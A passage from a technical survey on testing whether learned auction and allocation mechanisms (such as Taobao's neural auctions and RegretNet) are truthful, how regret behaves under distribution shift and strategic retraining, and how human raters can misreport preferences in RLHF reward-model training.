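An auditor who can set all the bids could run a more systematic test. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) motivates such tests with allegations the US Department of Justice made in 2023 about non-truthful auctions. The tester picks a bidder and a set of rival bids at random, then compares what the bidder receives when she makes two different bids. If the higher bid gets her less, the allocation can't be truthful.

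An allocation rule is ε-far from truthful if making it truthful would require changing its outcome at a share ε or more of all bid profiles. With n bidders and m bid levels, on the order of n·log(m)/ε queries are enough to detect an ε-far rule with high probability, and no method can do much better. Finding a single hidden violation can take around 2ⁿ queries even if each bidder has only two possible bids, which is about a billion queries for 30 bidders.

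The distance ε counts all bid profiles equally, including those that real bidders rarely produce and those where misreporting gains little. Tests on live or logged auctions instead give most weight to common situations. The tests an auditor can run also depend on her access, since an ordinary advertiser can't choose her rivals' bids.

### A neural auction at Taobao

By 2021 Alibaba's shopping site Taobao was using a learned auction called Deep Neural Auction (DNA). *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an extension of the generalized second-price auction (GSP), the usual format for selling several ad slots at once. GSP ranks ads by bid times predicted click rate and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept her slot. DNA keeps this pricing rule but replaces the ranking formula with a neural network whose score always rises with the bid.

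These two properties make the auction truthful for value maximizers. A value maximizer wants the best slot she can get without exceeding a maximum price per click, and prefers a lower price only when the slot is the same. Liu and colleagues argue that this describes Taobao's advertisers, many of whom use automated bidding to get as many clicks or sales as possible within cost limits.

Someone who maximizes value minus payment may behave very differently from a value maximizer. Suppose the top slot brings 10 clicks and the second brings 9, a click is worth 1 to an advertiser, and her rivals bid 0.8 and 0.2. In GSP, a truthful bid wins her the top slot at 0.8 per click, for a profit of 2. A bid of 0.5 wins the second slot at 0.2 per click, for a profit of 7.2. A value maximizer would still choose the top slot.

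DNA's guarantee has a gap even for value maximizers, because changing the bid could also affect the score through other network inputs that may be related to it. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the auction offline on 1,000 page views, trying 100 random bids between zero and twice the logged bid for each advertiser. They took the logged bid as the most she was willing to pay, and measured how much value she could add within that limit and how much she could save on the same slot. The added value was zero, and the saving was between 0.028 and 0.118 per cent of her payment, depending on what DNA was trained to optimise. In a comparable first-price auction, the saving was 13 to 22 per cent.

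Because each advertiser submits only one number, 100 random bids cover the range well. The larger uncertainty is what advertisers want. *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising*, a 2024 paper on a newer Taobao auction, reports incentive tests for advertisers who maximize value minus payment. GSP has zero violation for value maximizers, but in these tests it scored 14.7 or 18.3 per cent, depending on the assumed distribution of values, while DNA scored 8.4 or 10.1 per cent.

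### Deployed auctions since 2024

The newer Taobao auction, CGA, predicts how ads shown together affect each other's clicks. Its designers trained the payment network the same way as RegretNet. CGA's violation was 2.1 and 3.7 per cent in the same tests. The ads came from real logs, but the researchers drew the advertisers' values from uniform and exponential distributions, so the figures don't describe Taobao's actual advertisers.

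The tests multiplied each bid by 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) uses the same ten factors to check whether a higher bid ever removes an ad from the auction. A grid this coarse can miss small lies. In the toy auction with values 0.9 and 0.8, the first bidder's regret is 0.002, but multiplying her bid by 0.8 makes her lose, so the test finds no profitable lie.

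*Deep Automated Mechanism Design for Integrating Ad Auction and Allocation in Feed* (2024) describes MIAA, an auction mechanism from the delivery platform Meituan. MIAA is an affine maximizer, so it is truthful by construction, but the proof assumes that predicted click rates are correct. If the predictions are too high for one position and too low for another, an advertiser may prefer a position she wouldn't get by bidding truthfully. On average, predictions for each position were within about 2 per cent of the actual rates, though errors for individual ads could be larger.

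| Auction | Basis for truthfulness | Violation measured offline | Online trial | Results reported online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, Taobao | Score rises with the bid, lowest winning price | Up to 0.118% of payment, for value maximizers | 1% of traffic, two weeks in 2021 | Clicks, conversions and sales at equal revenue |
| MIAA, Meituan | Affine maximizer | None reported | 5% of traffic, two months in 2023 | Revenue and sales |
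| CGA, Taobao | Training against regret | 2.1% or 3.7% of utility | 2% of traffic, one week in 2023 | Revenue, clicks, sales and advertisers' return on spending |

Two 2025 designs for advertising platforms, *EGA-V1* and *EGA-V2*, also train their payments to reduce regret. *EGA-V1* describes the result as approximately truthful, but its regret formula appears to hold the displayed ads fixed while the bid changes. If so, the formula would not measure the gain from a false bid that wins an advertiser a better or cheaper position.

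### Why online trials leave incentives out

None of the three online trials in the table measured incentives. The MIAA paper explains that Meituan could split its users between the old and new auctions but not its advertisers, so the trial could hardly show how the new rule would change advertisers' bids. Advertisers also had little reason to adjust their bids, because only 5 per cent of traffic was under the new rule.

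A trial like this can make an untruthful auction look very profitable. Suppose a seller with two bidders, whose values are uniform on [0,1], switches 1 per cent of his second-price auctions to first-price. If the bidders keep bidding truthfully, average revenue in those auctions doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. Once he switches every auction, their best strategy is to bid half their values, and average revenue falls back to 1/3.

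In the CGA trial, revenue rose by 3.2 per cent and advertisers' return on spending rose by 3.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that the extra revenue came from better ad placement, not inflated payments. That is plausible, but advertisers who benefit from a new rule may benefit even more by lowering their bids.

Splitting the advertisers instead creates another problem, because both groups compete for the same slots. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) reports unpredictable bias in second-price ad markets whether the experiment splits users or advertisers. Bidders behave differently when two rules run side by side, so their bids during a trial may not match their bids under either rule alone.

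## What happens when participants differ from the training data

Most of the regret figures so far describe bidders who resemble those in the training sample. Real bidders' values may follow another distribution, and there may be more or fewer bidders or items. An honest bidder's rivals may misreport, making bids that truthful rivals would rarely make. Bidders who know that the seller trains on their bids may also change them to get a more favourable auction later.

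### The same rule with other bidders

In the toy auction, the winner pays 0.98 times the lower bid plus 0.02 times her own. When both values are uniform on [0,1], bidder 1's expected ex post regret is 0.0033. Suppose the seller uses the same rule when bidder 1's values are uniform on [0.8,1] and bidder 2's are uniform on [0,0.2]. Bidder 1 always wins, and her regret is still 0.02(v₁ − v₂). But v₁ − v₂ now averages 0.8, so her expected regret is 0.016, almost five times as high.

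Her ex interim gain rises far more. With the old distribution, a bidder with value 0.9 could gain only about 0.00016 by lying, because she sometimes lost the item when she bid lower. Against a rival who never bids above 0.2, she can lower her bid to 0.2 and still win every time. This 0.7 reduction saves her 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, almost 90 times the earlier gain.

| Rule | Bidder 1's expected regret, old values | New values | Ex interim gain at value 0.9, old values | New values |
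|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner pays 0.98 × lower bid + 0.02 × own bid | 0.0033 | 0.016 | 0.00016 | 0.014 |
| Winner pays half her own bid | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.35 |

The second-price auction and menus that don't depend on the bidder's own report stay truthful when the distribution of bidders' values changes, because their proofs don't rely on any particular distribution. The auction in the last row is BIC only for the uniform distribution, so its guarantee doesn't hold for other distributions.

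The toy auction's worst ex post regret is at most 0.02 under either distribution. A certificate that covers every profile would therefore remain valid as long as the new bids stay within the certified range. A certificate for [0,1] doesn't cover a bid of 1.2. Averages over test profiles don't carry over to new bidders. Neither does the conformal guarantee of Lotan and colleagues, which requires new profiles to come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

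### How much a shift can add to regret

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For an old density p and a new density q, TV equals the integral of q − p over the profiles that are more likely under q than under p.

Suppose regret r(v) always lies between 0 and M. Then

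new average − old average = ∫ r(v)·(q(v) − p(v)) dv ≤ M · ∫ max(q(v) − p(v), 0) dv = M·TV.

The inequality drops the profiles that have become less likely and replaces r(v) with M at the others, so expected regret after the shift is at most the old expected regret plus M·TV.

In the toy example, the new profiles fill a corner that makes up 4 per cent of the old square, so the distance is 0.96. Even with M = 0.02, the largest regret this auction allows, the bound is 0.0033 + 0.0192 = 0.0225. This is larger than M, so the bound is uninformative.

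Small shifts also give poor bounds. Suppose both bidders' values rise by 0.01, to a uniform distribution on [0.01,1.01]. The distance is about 0.02. A seller who knows only that regret can't exceed the item's value has to use an M of about 1, which gives a bound of 0.023. Yet the toy auction's regret depends only on the difference between the values, so it hasn't changed.

With three bidders and ten items, the same shift affects 30 values, and the distance grows to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 0.26. Regret could be as high as 10, so the bound allows it to increase by up to 2.6. The average bidder in RegretFormer's auction of that size pays only about 2.

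Nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the auction, because the shift may make the profiles where the auction fails more common. In the earlier example of a second-price auction, the winner pays her own bid in full if the lower bid is under 0.001, and expected regret per bidder is about 0.0005. Now suppose that in 1 per cent of sales, bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 0. Bidder 1's regret in those sales is 1, so her expected regret rises to about 0.0105, which is the most the bound allows.

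The seller also can't estimate the distance from her data alone, because two samples will almost certainly have no profile in common whether they come from the same continuous distribution or from distributions that don't overlap. She has to assume something about the shape of the distributions, such as how smooth they are.

### A mismatch theorem and its test

*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for a learned mechanism that divides resources, such as computing time, among people who pay nothing. The paper starts from the proportional-fairness mechanism, which maximises the product of everyone's utilities.

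That mechanism isn't truthful. In one of their examples, two people share one unit of each of two resources. The first person values the resources at 1 and 0.5, and the second values them at 1 and 0.25. If both report truthfully, the first person gets all of the second resource and a quarter of the first, which is worth 0.75 to her. If she claims to value the second resource at barely more than 0.25, she still gets all of it, and her share of the first rises to three-eighths. Her utility rises by 17 per cent, to 0.875.

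The learned version, RPF-Net, adds a penalty to the maximisation. A neural network computes this penalty to steer the result away from the allocations that a liar would aim for. If the mechanism's expected regret is at most ε on the training distribution, the theorem limits it on another distribution to

ε + 2·m·v̄·x̄·TV,

where m is the number of resources, v̄ the highest value and x̄ the highest demand. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because regret is never negative and the derivation above therefore applies. Even without that factor, two resources and a distance of 0.01 would add 0.02 when values and demands go up to 1. The original proportional-fairness mechanism, with no penalty at all, has an average regret of only 0.0037 in the experiments.

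RPF-Net did much better in practice than the theorem promises. Zeng and colleagues trained it for two people and two resources on three kinds of data, then tested each version on truthful reports:

| Training data | Average regret on truthful reports |
|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 0.00040 |
| Truthful reports plus random noise, occasionally large | 0.00053 |
| Each person's best lie against the original mechanism | 0.00074 |

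Training on lies nearly doubled the regret, but it was still a fifth of the original mechanism's regret, and the product of utilities hardly changed. The regret figures come from a gradient search, so true regret may be higher. Also, the liars in the third dataset were trying to profit from the old mechanism, and people who knew that their reports would train the next one might have lied differently.

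### More bidders or more items

The total variation bound doesn't help when the size of the auction changes. A seller could treat a two-bidder auction as a three-bidder auction in which the third bidder values everything at zero. But ordinary three-bidder profiles almost never include such a bidder, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, its maximum.

A more basic problem is that training on auctions of one size doesn't distinguish between rules that differ only at other sizes. Suppose a network trained on two bidders gives a single item to the highest bidder and charges her the average of the losing bids. With two bidders, this is the second-price auction. With three bidders who value the item at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the second bidder can gain 0.3 by bidding 0.95 instead of 0.8 and winning at a price of 0.5.

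RegretNet accepts only one auction size, but RegretFormer can process any number of bidders and items. Ivanov and colleagues trained each RegretFormer network on one size and tested it on others. The networks had an estimated regret below 0.002 at the sizes they were trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Revenue | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 2×2 | 0.669 | 0.038 |
| 1×2 | 2×3 | 1.056 | 0.072 |
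| 2×2 | 1×2 | 0.768 | 0.217 |
| 2×2 | 2×3 | 1.412 | 0.012 |
| 2×5 | 2×3 | 1.415 | 0.001 |
| 2×5 | 3×10 | 4.884 | 0.280 |
| 3×10 | 2×5 | 2.754 | 0.102 |

Changing the number of items did little harm if the number of bidders stayed the same, especially when there were fewer items in testing than in training. Changing the number of bidders did much more harm. The network trained on one bidder and used with two also earned less than separate Myerson auctions, which earn 0.833 with no regret.

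A network trained on two bidders charged a single bidder 0.768 on average for items worth 1 to her in total. The optimal truthful auction earns only 0.549. A truthful bidder therefore kept at most 0.232 on average, and the lies the search found would have nearly doubled that.

These figures come from the same weak search that missed most of RegretFormer's regret in tests by You and colleagues, so the small ones, such as the 0.001 in the fifth row, may understate the true violations.

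Training on several auction sizes helped. Ivanov and colleagues trained a RegretFormer on five of the ten sizes with two or three bidders and three to seven items, then tested it on the other five. Its estimated regret on those five averaged 0.0048, compared with about 0.0040 for a network trained on all ten. A RegretNet that treated missing bids as zeros had an average regret of 0.066.

RegretFormer's regret was highest, at 0.0087, in the largest auction tested, which had three bidders and seven items. Every test used a number of bidders that had appeared in training, so the tests did not cover the case in which the networks trained on a single size had failed.

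Learned voting rules have a similar problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes experiments by Hornischer and Terzopoulou with networks trained to imitate standard voting rules. The networks predicted the winners accurately but often violated the principles that define those rules when the votes came from unfamiliar distributions.

### When the other bidders misreport

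Strategyproofness has to hold even if all the rivals lie, but regret tests normally assume that they are truthful. These tests don't necessarily cover lying rivals, even though any false bid could also be the truthful bid of someone with different values and so falls within the support of the distribution (the range of profiles that can occur).

This argument nearly works if expected regret is exactly zero, because regret is then zero at almost every profile and it hardly matters which profiles lying rivals produce. But a rival who always makes the same bid might still produce profiles where regret is positive.

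When expected regret is positive, its size depends on how often each profile occurs. The earlier auction charges the winner her own bid if the lower bid is under 0.001. A truthful rival bids that low once in a thousand sales, but a rival who has run out of money, or who has agreed to let bidder 1 win, may bid zero every time. Bidder 1's regret is then her entire value, or 0.5 on average, which is a thousand times the regret in a test with truthful rivals.

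Suppose that when bidder 1's rivals lie, no combination of their bids becomes more than c times as likely as it would be if they were truthful, whatever bidder 1's value. Each combination then contributes at most c times as much to her expected regret, so the total is at most c times what it would be if they were truthful.

If the rival in the toy auction halves all her bids, they are uniform on [0,0.5] and each is twice as likely as before. The bound is then 0.0067, while the total variation bound with M = 1 would be 0.503. Bidder 1's actual expected regret is 0.0058. No finite c exists for the rival who always bids zero. The factor c also grows quickly with the number of items. If a rival halves her bids for ten items, some combinations become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

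### Guarantees that protect only revenue

Several robustness results for auctions do not address incentives because the auctions they cover are strategyproof for any distribution of bidders' values. If the seller misjudges the distribution, she loses revenue, but bidders still have no incentive to misreport their values.

A learned mechanism's revenue can suffer badly when participants differ from the training data. Suppose a buyer always values an item at 1, but 1 per cent of the seller's records wrongly show a value of 1,000. According to those records, a price of 1,000 would earn 10 per sale on average and a price of 1 would earn 1, so the seller chooses 1,000 and sells nothing.

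Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021), in *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions*, avoid such mistakes for a single item by assuming that the true distribution is regular, meaning that a bidder's marginal profit, introduced earlier for Myerson's auction, never falls as her value rises. The seller considers all regular distributions whose cumulative probabilities are within α of the ones she was given. She builds the most pessimistic one, with the lowest values, from these and runs Myerson's auction for it.

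This works because an auction that is optimal for one distribution earns at least as much when bidders' values tend to be higher. For a single bidder, the share of optimal revenue lost is at most of order √α, or of order α if the distribution's tail is no heavier than that of an exponential distribution. No method can do substantially better in either case.

A seller can't protect herself against regret by assuming low values for everyone. In the toy auction, bidder 1's regret rises when her own values are higher and falls when bidder 2's values are higher.

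Kher and Zampetakis (2025) ask in *Safely Learning Optimal Auctions* whether a seller can check the regularity assumption. They use testable learning, a framework that Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023. The algorithm must either produce a good result or report that the data violate its assumptions.

Kher and Zampetakis show that regularity can't be tested under the original definition. For example, if one buyer in a million values the item at a billion, a price of a billion earns an average of 1,000 per buyer. But a sample of 10,000 buyers will probably contain no such buyer, so the seller can't tell from the sample that her revenue is far below the optimum.

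They instead compare the seller's revenue with a more modest target, the best revenue possible for any regular distribution close to the real one. The algorithm either earns high revenue relative to that target or reports that the real distribution isn't regular.

They also provide a test of whether the Bulow–Klemperer theorem applies to a dataset. In the theorem's basic form, a second-price auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much as the optimal auction without her. This holds for two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], since the optimal auction earns 0.417 and a second-price auction with three bidders earns 0.5. But it fails if each bidder's value is 1,000 with a probability of 1 per cent and 1 otherwise, since the optimal auction for one bidder earns 10 and a second-price auction for two earns about 1.1.

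A similar warning system for regret would be useful, but it would have only bids to work with. Suppose values double, so that they are uniform on [0,2], and every bidder bids half their value. The bids then have the same distribution as truthful bids did before the change, so no test on the bids alone could detect it. Bidders have a reason to underbid in this way if the seller uses past bids to set future prices.

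### Bidders who shape the auction

The auctions so far in this section had fixed rules. A seller who keeps computing new rules from past bids gives bidders a reason to lie even if each auction is strategyproof on its own, as with the minimum prices in the previous section.

Suppose a seller computes Myerson's optimal auction from the past bids of two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1]. If bidder 1 halves all her bids, the seller infers that her values are uniform on [0,0.5]. Her minimum price falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The new auction also scores a bid of b from her as 2b − 0.5, while the same bid from her rival still scores 2b − 1.

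In one case, bidder 1 values the item at 0.8 and bidder 2 values it at 0.45. If both had always bid truthfully, bidder 1 would have paid 0.5. Now she bids 0.4, less than her rival's bid, and still wins, at a price of 0.25. Averaged over all values, her utility rises from 0.083 to 0.156.

In *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2019) tested such manipulation on learned auctions. Their strategic bidder doesn't know how the seller trains the auction. She multiplies her values by a single factor, or by a separate factor for each item, observes her utility after the seller retrains, and moves towards the factors that gave her higher utility. The other bidders are truthful. The table covers values drawn uniformly from [0,1].

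| Auction trained on the bids | Her utility if truthful | Her utility if strategic | Revenue if she is truthful | Revenue if she is strategic | Revenue of second-price auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyersonNet, 2×1 | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.417 | 0.304 | 0.333 |
| MyersonNet, 3×1 | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.530 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| MyersonNet, 4×1 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.612 | 0.570 | 0.600 |
| RegretNet, 2×2 | 0.149 | 0.306 | 0.882 | 0.696 | 0.667 |
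| RegretNet, 3×2 | 0.096 | 0.148 | 1.034 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

MyersonNet is truthful by construction, yet the strategic bidder doubled her utility in the smallest auction. With RegretNet in the 2×2 setting, she gained 0.157. Ivanov and colleagues measured a regret of only 0.00055 for RegretNet in a setting of that size, because regret includes only what a bidder can gain while the auction rule stays fixed.

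In four of the five auctions, a single strategic bidder pushed revenue below that of plain second-price auctions with no minimum price. The seller lost less when values followed an exponential distribution. In that case the strategic bidder gained 13 to 18 per cent, but the seller lost at most 2.5 per cent of revenue, and RegretNet still earned more than second-price auctions.

Real bidders may find it harder to learn such a strategy than the bidder in the experiments, who tried out different factors while the seller retrained the auction many times. The reported utilities also appear to leave out what she loses in the auctions that supply the seller's first data. But a bidder who understands that low bids lead to low minimum prices can start shading her bids without any trial and error.

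Manipulation doesn't always cost the seller money. In the strategy that the 2018 paper calls *thresholding at the monopoly price*, the bidder raises her bids when her value is low. *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet, 2019) gives a formula for such bids. When values are uniform on [0,1], a bidder with value x bids 0.25/(1 − x) if x is below 0.5 and bids truthfully otherwise.

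The chance that she bids at least r is then 0.25/r for any r between 0.25 and 0.5. If she were the only bidder, every minimum price in that range would earn the seller 0.25, so he loses nothing by choosing the lowest. She sometimes pays more than the item is worth to her, but she also wins it in cases where a minimum price of 0.5 would have prevented her from buying it. Against one truthful rival with uniform values, her average utility rises from 0.083 to 0.132, while her average payment stays at 0.208.

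### Limiting the influence of each bid

In *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (2019), Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "strategic overfitting". They designed a repeated auction that learns from past bids, earns nearly optimal revenue and still gives bidders an incentive to be truthful. Their result covers the incentives that the learning process creates, which the revenue guarantees above do not.

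One simple defence is to set each bidder's minimum price using only the other bidders' bids. Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues point out that this works only if bidders have similar values. It fails when one bidder values the items far more than the rest, which is also when a personal minimum price would earn the most.

If the seller does use a bidder's own past bids, even one of them can change the price a lot. Suppose a seller has ten past bids from one buyer, five of 1 and five of 0.5. Prices of 1 and 0.5 would have earned the same amount. If the buyer lowers a single bid from 1 to 0.5, the lower price would have earned more, so the seller chooses it and her future price is half what it might have been. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (Deng, Lavi and colleagues) studies how far bidders can lower a price that a seller computes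 this way.

Differential privacy prevents such jumps by adding randomness to the computation. It requires that changing one person's data multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is small. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (2018) uses a related method, joint differential privacy, to limit how much a bid in one round can affect the bidder's utility in later rounds. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021) combines differential privacy with RegretNet, so that bidders gain little by influencing the network's training distribution.

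Differential privacy reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a bidder expects a total utility of 10 from later rounds. Changing one bid can then raise that utility by at most about 0.01. In a second-price auction against a rival with uniform values, bidding d below her true value lowers her utility by d²/2 on average. Underbidding by up to about 0.14 could therefore still be profitable.

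The protection is also weaker against a buyer who supplies much of the data. If she changes 1,000 bids, the limit on their combined effect is a factor of e^(1,000 × 0.001), or about 2.7, which would allow her to more than double her later utility.

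## Reward models learned from people who may misreport

A seller who computes auction rules from past bids gives bidders a reason to distort their bids. Developers who train language models on human judgments may face the same problem. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. Human raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

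In mechanism design terms, the raters' comparisons are the reports, and a rater's type is what she really wants from the model. The reward model combines the reports, and the outcome is the trained model's policy, meaning the probability that it gives each possible answer. Raters don't usually pay for the policy they get, so RLHF is closer to a vote than to an auction.

### One rater who exaggerates

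Suppose three raters say how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true preferences are 4, 5 and 6. If the developer uses the average, truthful reports give 5. The third rater can raise the average to 6, the level she prefers, by reporting 9 instead.

If the developer uses the median, her report of 9 changes nothing, because the middle report is still 5. She can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which takes it further from 6. In effect, the other two reports give her a menu of every level from 4 to 5, and the median is the level on that menu closest to the one she wants. The argument works for any number of raters, provided that each prefers levels closer to her own.

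The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far away the extreme reports are, even when they are honest. If three people truly want 4, 4 and 10, the median is 4.

### The price of strategyproof feedback

Real answers differ in many ways at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models a rater's reward for an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's features. A strategic rater compares answers as if her weights were different.

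In one example, answer A has 0.5 of each of two features, while answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, each with a weight of 1. A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so a method that maximises total reward chooses A, which gives the first rater 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting a weight of −1, A's reported total falls to 0.5. The method then chooses B, which gives her 0.75. This lie works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published method, and, in a similar example, against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

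A single rater who misreports can eliminate almost all of the total reward. Suppose ten raters value A at 1 each, and an eleventh values only B, at 0.01. B also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to value that feature at slightly more than 10, the method chooses B, and the true total reward falls from 10 to 0.01.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward for k raters. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance and has at least three possible outcomes must always choose one fixed voter's favourite. Suppose that voter is one of ten raters. She values her favourite answer at 1 and a compromise at 0.99, while the other nine value the compromise at 1 and her favourite at 0. The rule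 chooses her favourite, for a total reward of 1, although the compromise would have yielded 9.99.

The proof for rules that use chance seems to have a gap. It relies on a theorem about rules that use only each voter's ranking, but an RLHF method can also respond to the strength of preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe characterising all the strategyproof rules of this broader kind as a long-standing open problem.

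### A median for every feature

To get past the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can vary each feature independently within fixed limits. The best policy then includes as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of the rest. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result within the margins of estimation error.

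If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would amount to a majority vote on each feature. Every rater would then do best by reporting truthfully, because a rater who is losing the vote on a feature can't change the result by exaggerating their preference.

This fails when features are linked. Take answers A and B from the first example, and three raters whose weights on the two features are (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.8) and (2, 0.8). The medians are 1 and 0.8, so A wins by 0.9 to 0.75. The first rater prefers B, because it is worth 0.75 to her and A is worth 0.7. If she claims a weight of 2 on the first feature, the medians become 2 and 0.8, and B wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Features of real answers are often linked. For example, a more thorough answer is usually longer.

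Estimation error also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. In the usual statistical model, a rater doesn't always pick the answer she prefers, and she errs more often when she likes the two almost equally. Suppose she slightly prefers answers with jokes and picks them 55 per cent of the time. In 25 comparisons, she has a 31 per cent chance of picking the plain answer more often, which would count as a vote against jokes. She can avoid this by always picking the answer with jokes.

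Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the gain from such lies to the order of

κ·√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per rater, and κ a measure of how poorly her comparisons cover the policies that could result. Even if κ and the unstated constant are both 1, a limit of 0.01 takes 150,000 comparisons per rater for 15 features and 40 million for 4,000.

They also conclude that the algorithm approaches the best possible average reward as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof treats the median weight as close to the average in a large pool, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so the best policy includes as much of the feature as possible, but the algorithm uses the median of −1 and includes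 as little as possible, no matter how many raters take part.

### When ordinary RLHF is nearly truthful

Standard RLHF pools all comparisons without regard to who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that each rater's expected reward is then the same as it would be under a lottery in which the model answers each question by picking a rater at random and following her choice. They assume linear rewards, the same mix of questions in training and in use, and a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model implies.

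If raters always pick the answer they prefer, this lottery is strategyproof. A rater who picks A every time can't make it any more likely, and switching to B would make A less likely. Raters who choose less consistently can exaggerate. If one of ten raters prefers A but picks it only 70 per cent of the time, she can raise the chance of A by 3 percentage points by picking it every time.

The incentives change if developers train the model to give only the top-scoring answer. An and Du report a finding by Anand Siththaranjan and others that the usual reward model implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many pairwise comparisons they win. Suppose three raters compare four answers, and their true rankings, best first, are ABCD, BACD and CBAD. B wins seven comparisons, A six, C five and D none. If the first rater acts as if her ranking were ADCB, B wins only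 five, and her favourite, A, comes first with six. Actual RLHF is between the lottery and this winner-takes-all vote, since it pushes the model towards high scores but penalises large changes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated how much welfare is lost by using a truthful rule that picks a rater at random. They used real human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. In theory, the loss can be almost total when a few people care intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. In these four datasets, it was only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. The study did not measure how often raters lie.

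### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can make truthful reporting optimal for each participant without sacrificing total value. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share a fine-tuned model and its cost. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider then picks the model that maximizes the groups' total value minus a penalty for departing from the initial model.

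Without payments, Sun and colleagues show that a group can almost always gain by lying, for example by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer. Their remedy is the payment rule of an affine maximizer auction, with the penalty in the role of the boosts. Each group pays the amount by which its participation lowers the total for everyone else. An invented example with two groups and three candidate models shows the effect:

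| Model | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Humorous | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

If both groups report truthfully, the provider picks the balanced model. Group 1 could claim that the balanced model is worth only 2.0 to it, which would lower the model's reported total to 4.8, and the provider would pick the harmless model instead. Without payments, group 1 would gain 1.0 in value from this lie.

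With payments, the provider works out that group 2 alone would have chosen the humorous model, for a total of 3.5 after the penalty. The balanced model leaves group 2 with 2.8, so group 1 pays 0.7 and keeps 2.8. If group 1 lied to get the harmless model, group 2 would be left with 1.0, so group 1 would pay 2.5 and keep only 2.0.

If the reward models that the provider uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε on any answer, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. But ε is a maximum over all possible answers, so testing a sample of answers cannot establish it. The payments also take a lot of computation, because each group's payment requires another training run without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping those runs early, which keeps the mechanism truthful but can make payments negative. Reusing saved versions of the main model requires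 no extra training, but those versions depend on the group's own report, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Sun and colleagues simulated misreporting by two groups on Llama-2 7B, a small language model. One group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. When a group overstated its size or exaggerated its disagreement with the other, it got a model it liked better, but the payments more than cancelled the gain. The provider chose from a fixed set of blended models, and the payment formula guarantees this result in that case. The experiment therefore illustrates the proof but doesn't test whether real groups would report truthfully.

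### Raters who work for money

Many raters are paid workers who may not care how the model turns out but can still have reasons to lie. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk misreport their background or experience to get better-paid tasks.

Hao and Duan study workers who give feedback repeatedly and want their answers to carry more weight. Their platform later checks each answer against the facts, such as road-sensor data on whether a route was congested, and gives more weight to workers who were right. They prove that this makes truthful feedback optimal and that the average loss per round, compared with following the most accurate worker, shrinks towards zero.

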